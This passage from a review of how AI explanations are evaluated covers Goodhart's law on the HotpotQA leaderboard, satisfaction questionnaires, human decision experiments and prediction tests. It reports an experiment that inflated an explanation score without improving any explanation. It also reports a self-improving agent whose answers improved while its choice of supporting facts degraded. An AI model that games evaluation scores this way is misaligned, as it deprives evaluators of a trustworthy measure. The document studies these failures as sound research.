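That separation is less clear than it looks. Joint-F1 combines joint precision and joint recall, which both share a factor with the ratings. Its own loading is 0.55, so it could be linked to other factors as well. A different number of factors might also have grouped joint-F1 differently. Schuff and colleagues tried 14 methods of choosing the number, which gave answers from 1 to 19, and they chose four because four of the methods agreed on that number.

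### Whether the score wore out

Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlations within a 12-month window that they moved along the submission dates. The correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings was moderately positive at first, then weakened, and for some ratings became negative. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the law began as a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. Keith Hoskin reformulated it, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

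*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, following Manheim and Garrabrant.

- The score may reflect the goal only partly, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone.
- A link that holds for ordinary cases may break down at the extremes.
- Raising the score may do nothing for the goal, because the one does not cause the other.
- Somebody may deliberately game the score.

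A score can fail badly even when nobody cheats. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals true quality plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality.

The law is hard to apply here because there are so few systems. By the leaderboard's dates, no 12-month window contains more than five of the ten. The averages in the table do reproduce the decline. Joint-F1 and consistency rank the three systems from 2019 in the same order (a tau of 1), but for the five submitted between May 2020 and February 2021, tau is about −0.5. However, the average consistency ratings of those five range only from 5.8 to 6.1, and sampling error alone would make each average uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2 points, even if all 125 ratings of each system were independent. Leaving out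 AMGN changes tau to about −0.2, and adding FE2H on ALBERT changes it to 0.

The ratings also had little room to rise. By September 2019, HGN's consistency rating was 6.3, while correct answers with exactly the right facts got 6.1. Workers may not have been able to notice if later systems improved joint-F1. FE2H on ALBERT, the newest of the ten, had the highest joint-F1 and usability rating, and tied for the highest consistency rating. If developers' pursuit of joint-F1 had ruined it as a measure, one would expect this system's score and ratings to diverge most.

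Research on machine translation offers a close parallel. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, correlated BLEU scores with human ratings for groups of four German–English systems. The correlation was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, although the two groups differed by only one system. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems were too few to establish whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve. They also noted that BLEU's correlation with human ratings changed from year to year between 2006 and 2016, although the metric stayed mostly the same. The correlation was low while the competition included strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, and most metrics did well on the neural systems that came later. A score can therefore regain validity when the mix of systems changes.

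Summarisation researchers have met the same problem. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports that with 16 systems, the correlation between one version of ROUGE and human ratings could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.84. When two systems differed by less than half a ROUGE point, the score barely predicted which one people preferred. Recent papers claimed an average improvement of half a point. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that correlations fell among the best systems on some datasets but rose on others.

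Differences between raters are another possible cause, because a different group of five workers rated each HotpotQA system. Agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted subjective ratings, including their noise, and that the correlations were already stable with 20 questions. But extra questions cannot make up for having few systems or raters. In translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that replacing the usual ratings with expert ratings completely changed the ranking of metrics.

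Some of the published averages may also be wrong. AMGN scored 0.9 for perceived correctness, on a scale the table gives as 0 to 2, which is below the 1.0 for random answers. Yet AMGN's answers overlapped with the reference answers more than those of almost any other system in the study.

The decline is consistent with Goodhart's law, but noisy ratings of a few similar systems could easily have produced it too. Distinguishing between these causes would require ratings of many more entries from each year, and of systems from the same years whose developers ignored joint-F1. Either way, a small lead in joint-F1 among the best systems is poor evidence of a better explanation.

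### Raising a score on purpose

A later experiment gives clearer evidence that explanation scores can fail when used as targets. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines scores for explanations that highlight words in a text, including a score called comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is the model's confidence in its prediction given the full text, minus its confidence in the same prediction without the highlighted words. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

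Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise texts with words missing. When it found one, their program reported zero confidence in the original prediction, which raised comprehensiveness in the example to 0.7. For complete texts, the program returned the original model's output. On film reviews, one method's comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although its predictions and highlights stayed the same. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best method scored without the detector.

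FARM also depends on deleting text, so a similar trick might work on it, although Hsia and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment shows that a developer could raise such a score without improving any explanation, but it is not evidence that developers on the HotpotQA leaderboard did anything similar.

### Recommendations, and practice since

Schuff and colleagues recommend checking automatic scores against human evaluations, and repeating the check as systems change. A new task has too few systems for this check at first, so they accept that developers will have to trust an untested score for a time. Each check also applies only to the kind of user who took part in it.

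Schuff and colleagues also want leaderboards to regularly evaluate at least some entries with people, using both ratings and measures of behaviour, such as completion time and task success. Written comments can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. One worker complained that a question was about two players but the system had answered and explained for only one. They suggest that a new score could measure whether an answer fits its question.

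Finally, they recommend reporting several scores without averaging them, and ranking systems by Pareto fronts. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Removing the first front and repeating the comparison gives the second, and so on. On the human measures, IRC was in the first front although it ranked 63rd on the leaderboard, while AMGN, which ranked 16th, was in the second.

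The synthetic system that gave random answers with correct facts also reached the first front. No other system let workers finish as quickly with as little mental effort, which was enough to put it there however bad its answers were. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that with many measures and few systems, almost every system can end up in the first front, and that a developer could get a system there by optimising a single measure.

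No larger replication of the HotpotQA study appears to have followed, and the leaderboard still has no column for human ratings. Developers still aim for joint-F1. *Compiled Memory* (2026) uses it as the main score for a language-model agent that improves its own instructions. In an early version, the agent learned only from facts about reaching the answer, and its answers improved while its choice of supporting facts got worse. The developers then added an instruction that better answers did not count as an improvement if the choice of supporting facts got worse.

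*ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine people from industry and universities about evaluating explanations. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. Some doubted whether the scores reflected the quality of an explanation, and participants stressed that people still needed to verify the scores. The datasets were often too large to read through, so one participant's team checked a sample, which the participant called "not very satisfactory".

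## Asking people about explanations, and checking whether the explanations help them

Developers who distrust automatic scores can ask the people who read the explanations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes the hypothesis that a good explanation satisfies users and helps them form an accurate picture of the system, which leads to well-placed trust and better decisions. The paper recommends measuring each step separately. Questionnaires mostly measure satisfaction, while decision tasks measure whether people make better decisions. If the hypothesis were right, a questionnaire could often replace a more expensive experiment.

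### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. They drafted nine statements for users to agree or disagree with after using the system. One is that the explanation "seems complete", and another is that it "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software.

They asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. From the answers they calculated a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to 1:

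ratio = 2 × (share of raters who approve of the statement) − 1

They counted both "essential" and "useful" as approval. The average ratio ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the raters' background, which means about 72% to 80% approved. Some groups' averages were below 0.50, which Hoffman and colleagues cite as the critical value. Many raters found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers recalculated the results without it.

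They also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic has a maximum of 1 and is high when answers to the statements rise and fall together. A high alpha shows that the statements have something in common, but not what that is, so nine statements about how much people liked the software could also get a high alpha.

Hoffman and colleagues asked eight students and junior researchers to use the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but with only eight people it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were also easy to recognise, because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The study did not test an explanation that was detailed, fluent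 and false. A loan applicant who is given a false explanation, such as that their debts are too high, might still agree with nearly every statement on the scale.

### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, designed a questionnaire to be as quick as John Brooke's widely used System Usability Scale (1986). It is meant to measure what they call causability, the extent to which an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations". The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

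In one example, a doctor rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. This shows how to calculate the score, but one person's ratings can't show whether it is valid. Holzinger and colleagues wrote that they were still working on an evaluation study.

The lowest possible score is 0.2, and someone who is neutral about every statement produces a 0.6. All ten statements are favourable, so someone who strongly agrees with whatever they read will give a perfect score. The same person would give only 50 out of 100 on Brooke's scale, which alternates favourable and unfavourable statements.

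*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) cautions that both scales were built for brevity rather than absolute validity. For *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), researchers adapted the causability scale into a nine-item version. A panel of experts rejected the item stating that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, and the researchers reworded three others.

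Asking people more questions about an explanation does not necessarily yield much more information. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 explanations for qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust, and most of the ratings rose and fell together. Clinciu and colleagues had found the same pattern in ratings of informativeness and clarity.

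### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

Many researchers use no established scale and ask people to rate an explanation's clarity or usefulness, but other researchers may use the same word for something else. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. When Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what the researchers seemed to have measured, they found 71 distinct qualities.

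| Name in the papers | Number of meanings | Some of the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Grammaticality, readability, resemblance to human writing |
| Readability | 10 | Fluency, overall quality, usefulness for a task |
| Usability | 4 | Clarity, usefulness for a task, user satisfaction |
| Clarity | 4 | Ease of understanding, correct content |
| Informativeness | 4 | Amount of information, correct content |

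An explanation can be clear but wrong about the model, like the bank's sentence about debt payments. A reader who sees only a high average for "clarity" needs to know which question the raters answered, but the researchers did not give the question for 311 of the 478 evaluations. For 279, they did not define the quality either.

Howcroft and colleagues had trouble agreeing on which quality each evaluation measured. In a test on ten papers, their five most consistent annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25. The counts of meanings are therefore approximate, though vague descriptions in the papers caused part of the disagreement. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a standard form for recording such details, and some of its questions are based on Howcroft and colleagues' work.

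Better definitions would make ratings easier to compare, but ratings would still be opinions. In 207 of the 478 evaluations, people scored texts directly, and only 35 evaluations measured how well people performed a task.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people's opinions of explanations predict how well those people make decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either examples (four photographs of meals it rated as similar) or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

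In one experiment, 183 people saw both kinds of explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations, a different kind in each half of the experiment.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
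| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meal with the AI's help** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the examples, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredients. Yet the second group noticed the AI's mistakes more often with the examples. A developer who relied on that group's preferences would have chosen the explanations that left more errors uncorrected. Accuracy on the prediction task would not have helped the developer choose, because it was the same for both kinds of explanation.

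Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not reveal the difference either, since they were about the same with examples as with ingredients. People who saw explanations agreed slightly more that they understood how the AI had reached its recommendations (3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.67 without explanations).

The AI was wrong about six of the 24 meals, so each person probably saw about three mistakes with each kind of explanation. A difference of 15 percentage points is therefore roughly one extra correct answer for every two people. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

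They suspect that the preferences reversed because the two tasks take different amounts of mental effort. Someone predicting the AI's decision must study its explanation, and people found the examples less demanding. Someone who is only judging a meal can accept the AI's recommendation without examining the ingredients. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as the people in the prediction experiment had. Talking through their decisions may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But most were graduate students, whereas the earlier participants were online workers, which could also explain the difference.

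Explanations can also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### How copying the AI raises accuracy

In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The explanations seem to have helped, but people would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

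*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in several earlier studies, where explanations improved people's accuracy but the AI alone would have done better. The table gives three of those examples, including the meals, and the result of the paper's own experiment on beer reviews.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
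| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | 82% | 84% | 88% |

A simple calculation shows how an explanation can improve accuracy without conveying any information. Suppose a person who is right with probability h follows an AI that is right with probability a in a share s of cases, and follows it just as often when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

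s × a + (1 − s) × h

An explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI more often increases s, which improves accuracy whenever a is greater than h. With the figures for fake hotel reviews, persuading people to follow the AI in another 20% of cases would add 0.2 × (0.870 − 0.511), or about 7 percentage points, without teaching them anything about hotels, fake reviews or the AI.

Bansal and colleagues reduced this effect by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had around 100 participants. Some worked without the AI, while others saw its recommendation and confidence, with or without an explanation. For reviews, the explanation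 highlighted influential words or phrases. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. A bonus for high scores discouraged people from just copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either the AI or people alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve on showing confidence.

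The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less there because its mistakes were easy to see.

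They also tried explaining both of the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow the AI when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their accuracy, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Participants still liked the version with human-written explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful with these explanations, compared with 57% who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions.

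Researchers can tell whether an explanation improves people's judgement or only persuades them to agree with the AI by reporting accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. In the meal experiment, people were 3 percentage points more accurate with ingredients than with examples when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, examples would give higher overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong more than one time in six, and ingredients would do so if it was wrong less often. Improving the AI could therefore change which explanation gave the higher overall accuracy, even though the explanations had not changed.

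### Facts about the world

An explanation sometimes teaches people about the question rather than the model. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, asked five people to answer a question, read a language model's explanation and then answer again, and took the majority answer each time. They counted an explanation as useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, and as not useful if the answer was wrong afterwards. If the answer was right both times, they classed the explanation as "unsure", since people may not have needed it.

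The explanations came from GPT-3 and two smaller models. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts to answer, and OBQA, which is multiple choice.

| | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

BERTScore was almost unrelated to usefulness, with correlations of 0.041 and 0.055 on the two sets. Whether the model had answered correctly predicted usefulness no better. Joshi and colleagues then built a score that uses language models in place of the people answering. Its correlation with usefulness on StrategyQA was 0.227, which is higher but still weak.

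An explanation could count as useful even if it was false. One question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of Black American writers and artists that flourished in the 1920s. The model's explanation placed the movement's beginning in the late 1600s and Capone's birth in 1888. Joshi and colleagues classed this explanation as useful because it led people to the right answer, "yes". A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so anything that makes people change a wrong answer leads them to the right one.

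Joshi and colleagues also tested whether people could apply an explanation to new questions. For instance, one explanation gives the size of the Moscow Kremlin as 68 acres and of Disneyland as 85, to show that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. A new question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Useful explanations improved people's accuracy on such questions, while explanations in the "not useful" group often lowered it.

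This is evidence of learning, since people had to use the information in a new way. But the right answer depends on the sizes of the two places, not on what the model would say. If the model wrongly answered that the Kremlin was bigger, a person who had learned the sizes would get the question right and still fail to predict the model's answer. An explanation that accurately revealed why the model was wrong could also lead people to repeat its mistake, and Joshi and colleagues would class that explanation as not useful.

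### Longer explanations and more confidence

People often read a language model's answer and explanation as a single text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how such texts affect people's trust in the answer. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

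Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the models' normal explanations, people's AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

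In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some responses had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But the long explanations did not help them recognise wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

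People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that always worded its explanations this way. People's confidence then followed the answers' accuracy more closely.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and their accuracy was close to the model's, at 51% compared with 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% compared with 47% for PaLM 2. In earlier work that Steyvers and colleagues cite, online workers without specialist knowledge scored about 35% on similar questions without help. Participants therefore probably gained from the models, but mainly by adopting their answers. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the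 model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' answers, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell someone which answer is better.

The models in these experiments are much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so users who copy their answers are right more often and get less practice in noticing errors. We would need new experiments to find out whether people are now better at recognising the remaining mistakes.

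Some features of an answer may help people more than a longer explanation does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when the answers came with sources. Contradictions within an explanation also served as a warning. The paper recommends evaluating explanations by whether people rely on answers appropriately, as well as by fluency and satisfaction.

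### Judging explanations by the decisions they support

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should give more attention to actionability, meaning whether explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. It focuses on self-explanations, in which a language model explains its own output. These are usually plausible, but their faithfulness is questionable.

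Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness work poorly for language models. When a test deletes the words an explanation cites, as comprehensiveness does, a language model may still give the same answer from its general knowledge, or react to the odd wording of the edited text. The same model can also give different answers to the same input. The researchers therefore suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to examine. For instance, a model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

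This proposal is reasonable when the reader can check the argument independently. A doctor can compare the evidence with the patient's test results, whatever produced the text. The loan applicant cannot check "your debts are too high" this way, because it is a claim about how the bank decides.

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this limit. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness. Their proposal therefore depends on faithfulness, which they think current methods cannot measure reliably. Testing whether people can predict the model's behavior might provide some of the missing evidence, but they set this property, simulatability, aside in a footnote because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

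For decision support, they propose experiments that compare people with and without explanations on accuracy, calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), time, workload and harmful decisions to override the AI. They do not report running such an experiment. Measuring harmful overrides would show when people wrongly reject good advice, but researchers would also need to count how often people accept bad advice, because otherwise an explanation could score well just by being persuasive.

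People can also understand a model without making better decisions. An applicant who learns that a bank refuses everyone in their postcode can predict its decisions well, but may have no option except to try another bank. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes satisfaction, comprehension and team performance as separate levels of evaluation, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

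### Questions about the model itself

Researchers can avoid rewarding people for copying answers by asking questions about the model. *TalkToModel* (2022) did this in a user study of the system whose template sentences Cedro and Martens later analysed. Users ask the system about a machine learning model in ordinary language, and it runs the necessary calculations and replies. The study compared it with a dashboard, a set of charts and menus with similar functions.

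The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. They examined a model that predicts diabetes. Each participant used each system to answer five multiple-choice questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to the model's prediction for a particular patient. Knowing whether the patient had diabetes would not answer that question.

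| | Healthcare workers | Machine learning specialists |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference** | | |
| Found TalkToModel easier | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Felt more confident in their answers with it | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Would be more likely to use it | 73.3% | 53.8% |
| **Performance** | | |
| Questions answered, dashboard | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Questions answered, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 93.9% |
| Correct among those answered, dashboard | 66.1% | 62.5% |
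| Correct among those answered, TalkToModel | 91.8% | 100% |

Both groups did much better with TalkToModel. Counting unanswered questions as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with it and 49% with the dashboard. The specialists got 94% and 46%. The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. Yet only seven of the 13 specialists said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel, and one wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data themselves. Judging the system by their preferences would therefore understate how much it helped them with these questions.

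Part of the advantage came from the dashboard's layout. Almost half of the mistakes people made with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, because finding the answer took several steps. A better-designed dashboard might have narrowed the gap.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a newer conversational system with a dashboard. Both used the same methods to explain a model that predicts heart disease. The five participants, all with healthcare backgrounds, did not clearly prefer either. They found the conversation easier to start with, but the dashboard let them see information about the whole model and about one patient side by side. All three who gave interviews recommended combining the two. Five people are too few to contradict the TalkToModel result, but their comments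 suggest that the best format depends on what a clinician wants to find out.

TalkToModel's users could use the system while they answered questions, so the study measured how easily they could look up facts about the model. A nurse could find out that glucose affected the model's prediction for one patient more than age did, and still have little idea what the model would predict for the next patient.

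## Asking people to predict what the model will do

To find out whether the nurse has learned how the diabetes model behaves, researchers can describe a new patient, hide the model's output and ask the nurse to predict it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed tests of this kind in 2017. Hase and Bansal worked out a version that isolates the effect of explanations by having each person predict twice:

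1. Participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for new inputs.
3. They go back to the inputs from step 1 and now also see an explanation of each output.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The score is the gain in accuracy:

gain = share of correct predictions in step 4 − share of correct predictions in step 2

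If applicants predict 60% of a bank's decisions correctly before they see explanations and 72% afterwards, the gain is 12 percentage points. The 72% would mean little on its own. If the bank refused 90% of applicants, anyone who noticed could get 90% right by predicting refusal every time.

Participants never see explanations of the inputs whose outputs they have to predict, because an explanation can give the output away. For example, "You were refused because of your debts" already contains the decision. In several earlier experiments, people predicted the outputs for the same inputs that the explanations described.

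Hase and Bansal also ran a test with changed inputs. Participants see an input, the model's output for it and an edited version of the input, and they predict the model's output for the edited version. In the second round they also see an explanation of the original output. They can look at the explanation while they predict, because it explains the output for the original input, not the edited one.

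Predicting the model's output for a changed input can require less knowledge of the model than predicting its output for a new one. If an explanation attributes a refusal to the applicant's having spent only 14 months in their current job, a reader can guess what the model would decide if the same applicant had been there five years longer. To predict the decision on a different person's application, the reader has to know how the model weighs everything on the form.

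### Predicting the model's mistakes

Participants who know a subject well can predict an accurate model without understanding it. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability h, the model does so with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person gives their own answer as their prediction, it will match the model's with probability

h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

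With h and m both at 0.9, this is 0.82. An explanation that taught the person more about the subject would raise h, and therefore the score, even if it revealed nothing about the model. For example, telling the person the sizes of the Kremlin and Disneyland would raise the score for any model that usually gets such questions right.

If the model is wrong on half of the questions, m is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the value of h, so knowing the right answers doesn't help people predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that right and wrong outputs were equally common for both of the model's possible answers, and made sure participants knew this. The drawback is that the test no longer resembles ordinary use, where people see far more correct outputs than mistakes.

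Participants also need clear instructions, since many would otherwise give their own answer instead of the model's. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth called the model a "robot" and told people to guess its answer even if they thought that answer would be wrong.

### Learning a model's quirks from examples

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well people could predict a model's answers to questions about images. The model had some odd tendencies. When asked the colour of a small object, it would give the main colour of the scene, and when asked what the people in a picture were doing, it would name an activity even if there were no people.

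The 280 online workers each saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from about 1,000 possibilities. Some workers received feedback after each prediction for the first 50 images, and the last 50 images were the test.

| | Will Vicki be right? | What will Vicki answer? |
|---|---|---|
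| Always predicting "right", or Vicki's most common answer to that question | 58% | 31% |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback | 76% | 51% |

People learned a good deal about Vicki from fifty examples with feedback, including that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added explanations. One kind was a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. Two others were maps of the image areas that had influenced the answer. None made a significant difference to either task, even though most of the workers shown explanations saw them for the images they were being tested on. This was true whether people saw the explanations with feedback, without it or only during training. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in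 the explanations that weren't there.

People learned to predict the model when they got feedback, so the explanations did not fail simply because the task was too hard.

### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on two models. One model predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics took 39 tests between them and made 2,166 predictions about the models' outputs.

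The table gives the gains in percentage points. It groups the same predictions in two ways, by subject and by type of test. Before the explanations, people's predictions were correct about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Film reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the most important words or facts | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
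| Anchor | A rule that nearly always leads to the same output | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes and Prototype's gain on changed inputs are statistically distinguishable from zero, and even these have margins of error of nearly 9 points. With 20 figures in the table, we would expect about one to look significant by chance alone. The other methods may also have helped, but the study was too small to detect modest gains.

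An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do, as one film review shows. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its rating of an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it rated as negative. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" led to a positive rating. The edited version did not contain that word, so the explanation did not apply to it. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people predicted correctly seven times out of 13.

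Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. Composite explanations were among the highest rated, but did not clearly improve predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The data are consistent with a weak link between ratings and correct predictions, or with none.

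Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, because they could not look back at the examples while predicting new inputs. Some of the gain could also come from practice, because everyone studied the same examples twice and predicted the same inputs twice, always without explanations first. Measuring the effect of practice would require a group that completed both rounds without seeing explanations.

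### Huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided the practice problem by giving each participant only one condition. The study recruited 1,150 online workers and used three image models, with about 30 people per condition for each model. Six groups saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to the model's output, with a different explanation method for each group. A seventh group saw no explanations. An eighth saw maps of the most eye-catching areas, made without using the model, to check whether any map would make people pay more attention.

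Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, and could look back at the earlier examples. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A single utility score combines the three rounds. On the first model, people averaged about 82% correct with Grad-CAM, the best method, compared with 62% without explanations, which gives a utility of 1.34.

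| Model's task | Without explanations | Best heatmap | Best utility | Utility of the unrelated map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies or wolves | 62% | 82% | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Kit foxes or red foxes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.94 |

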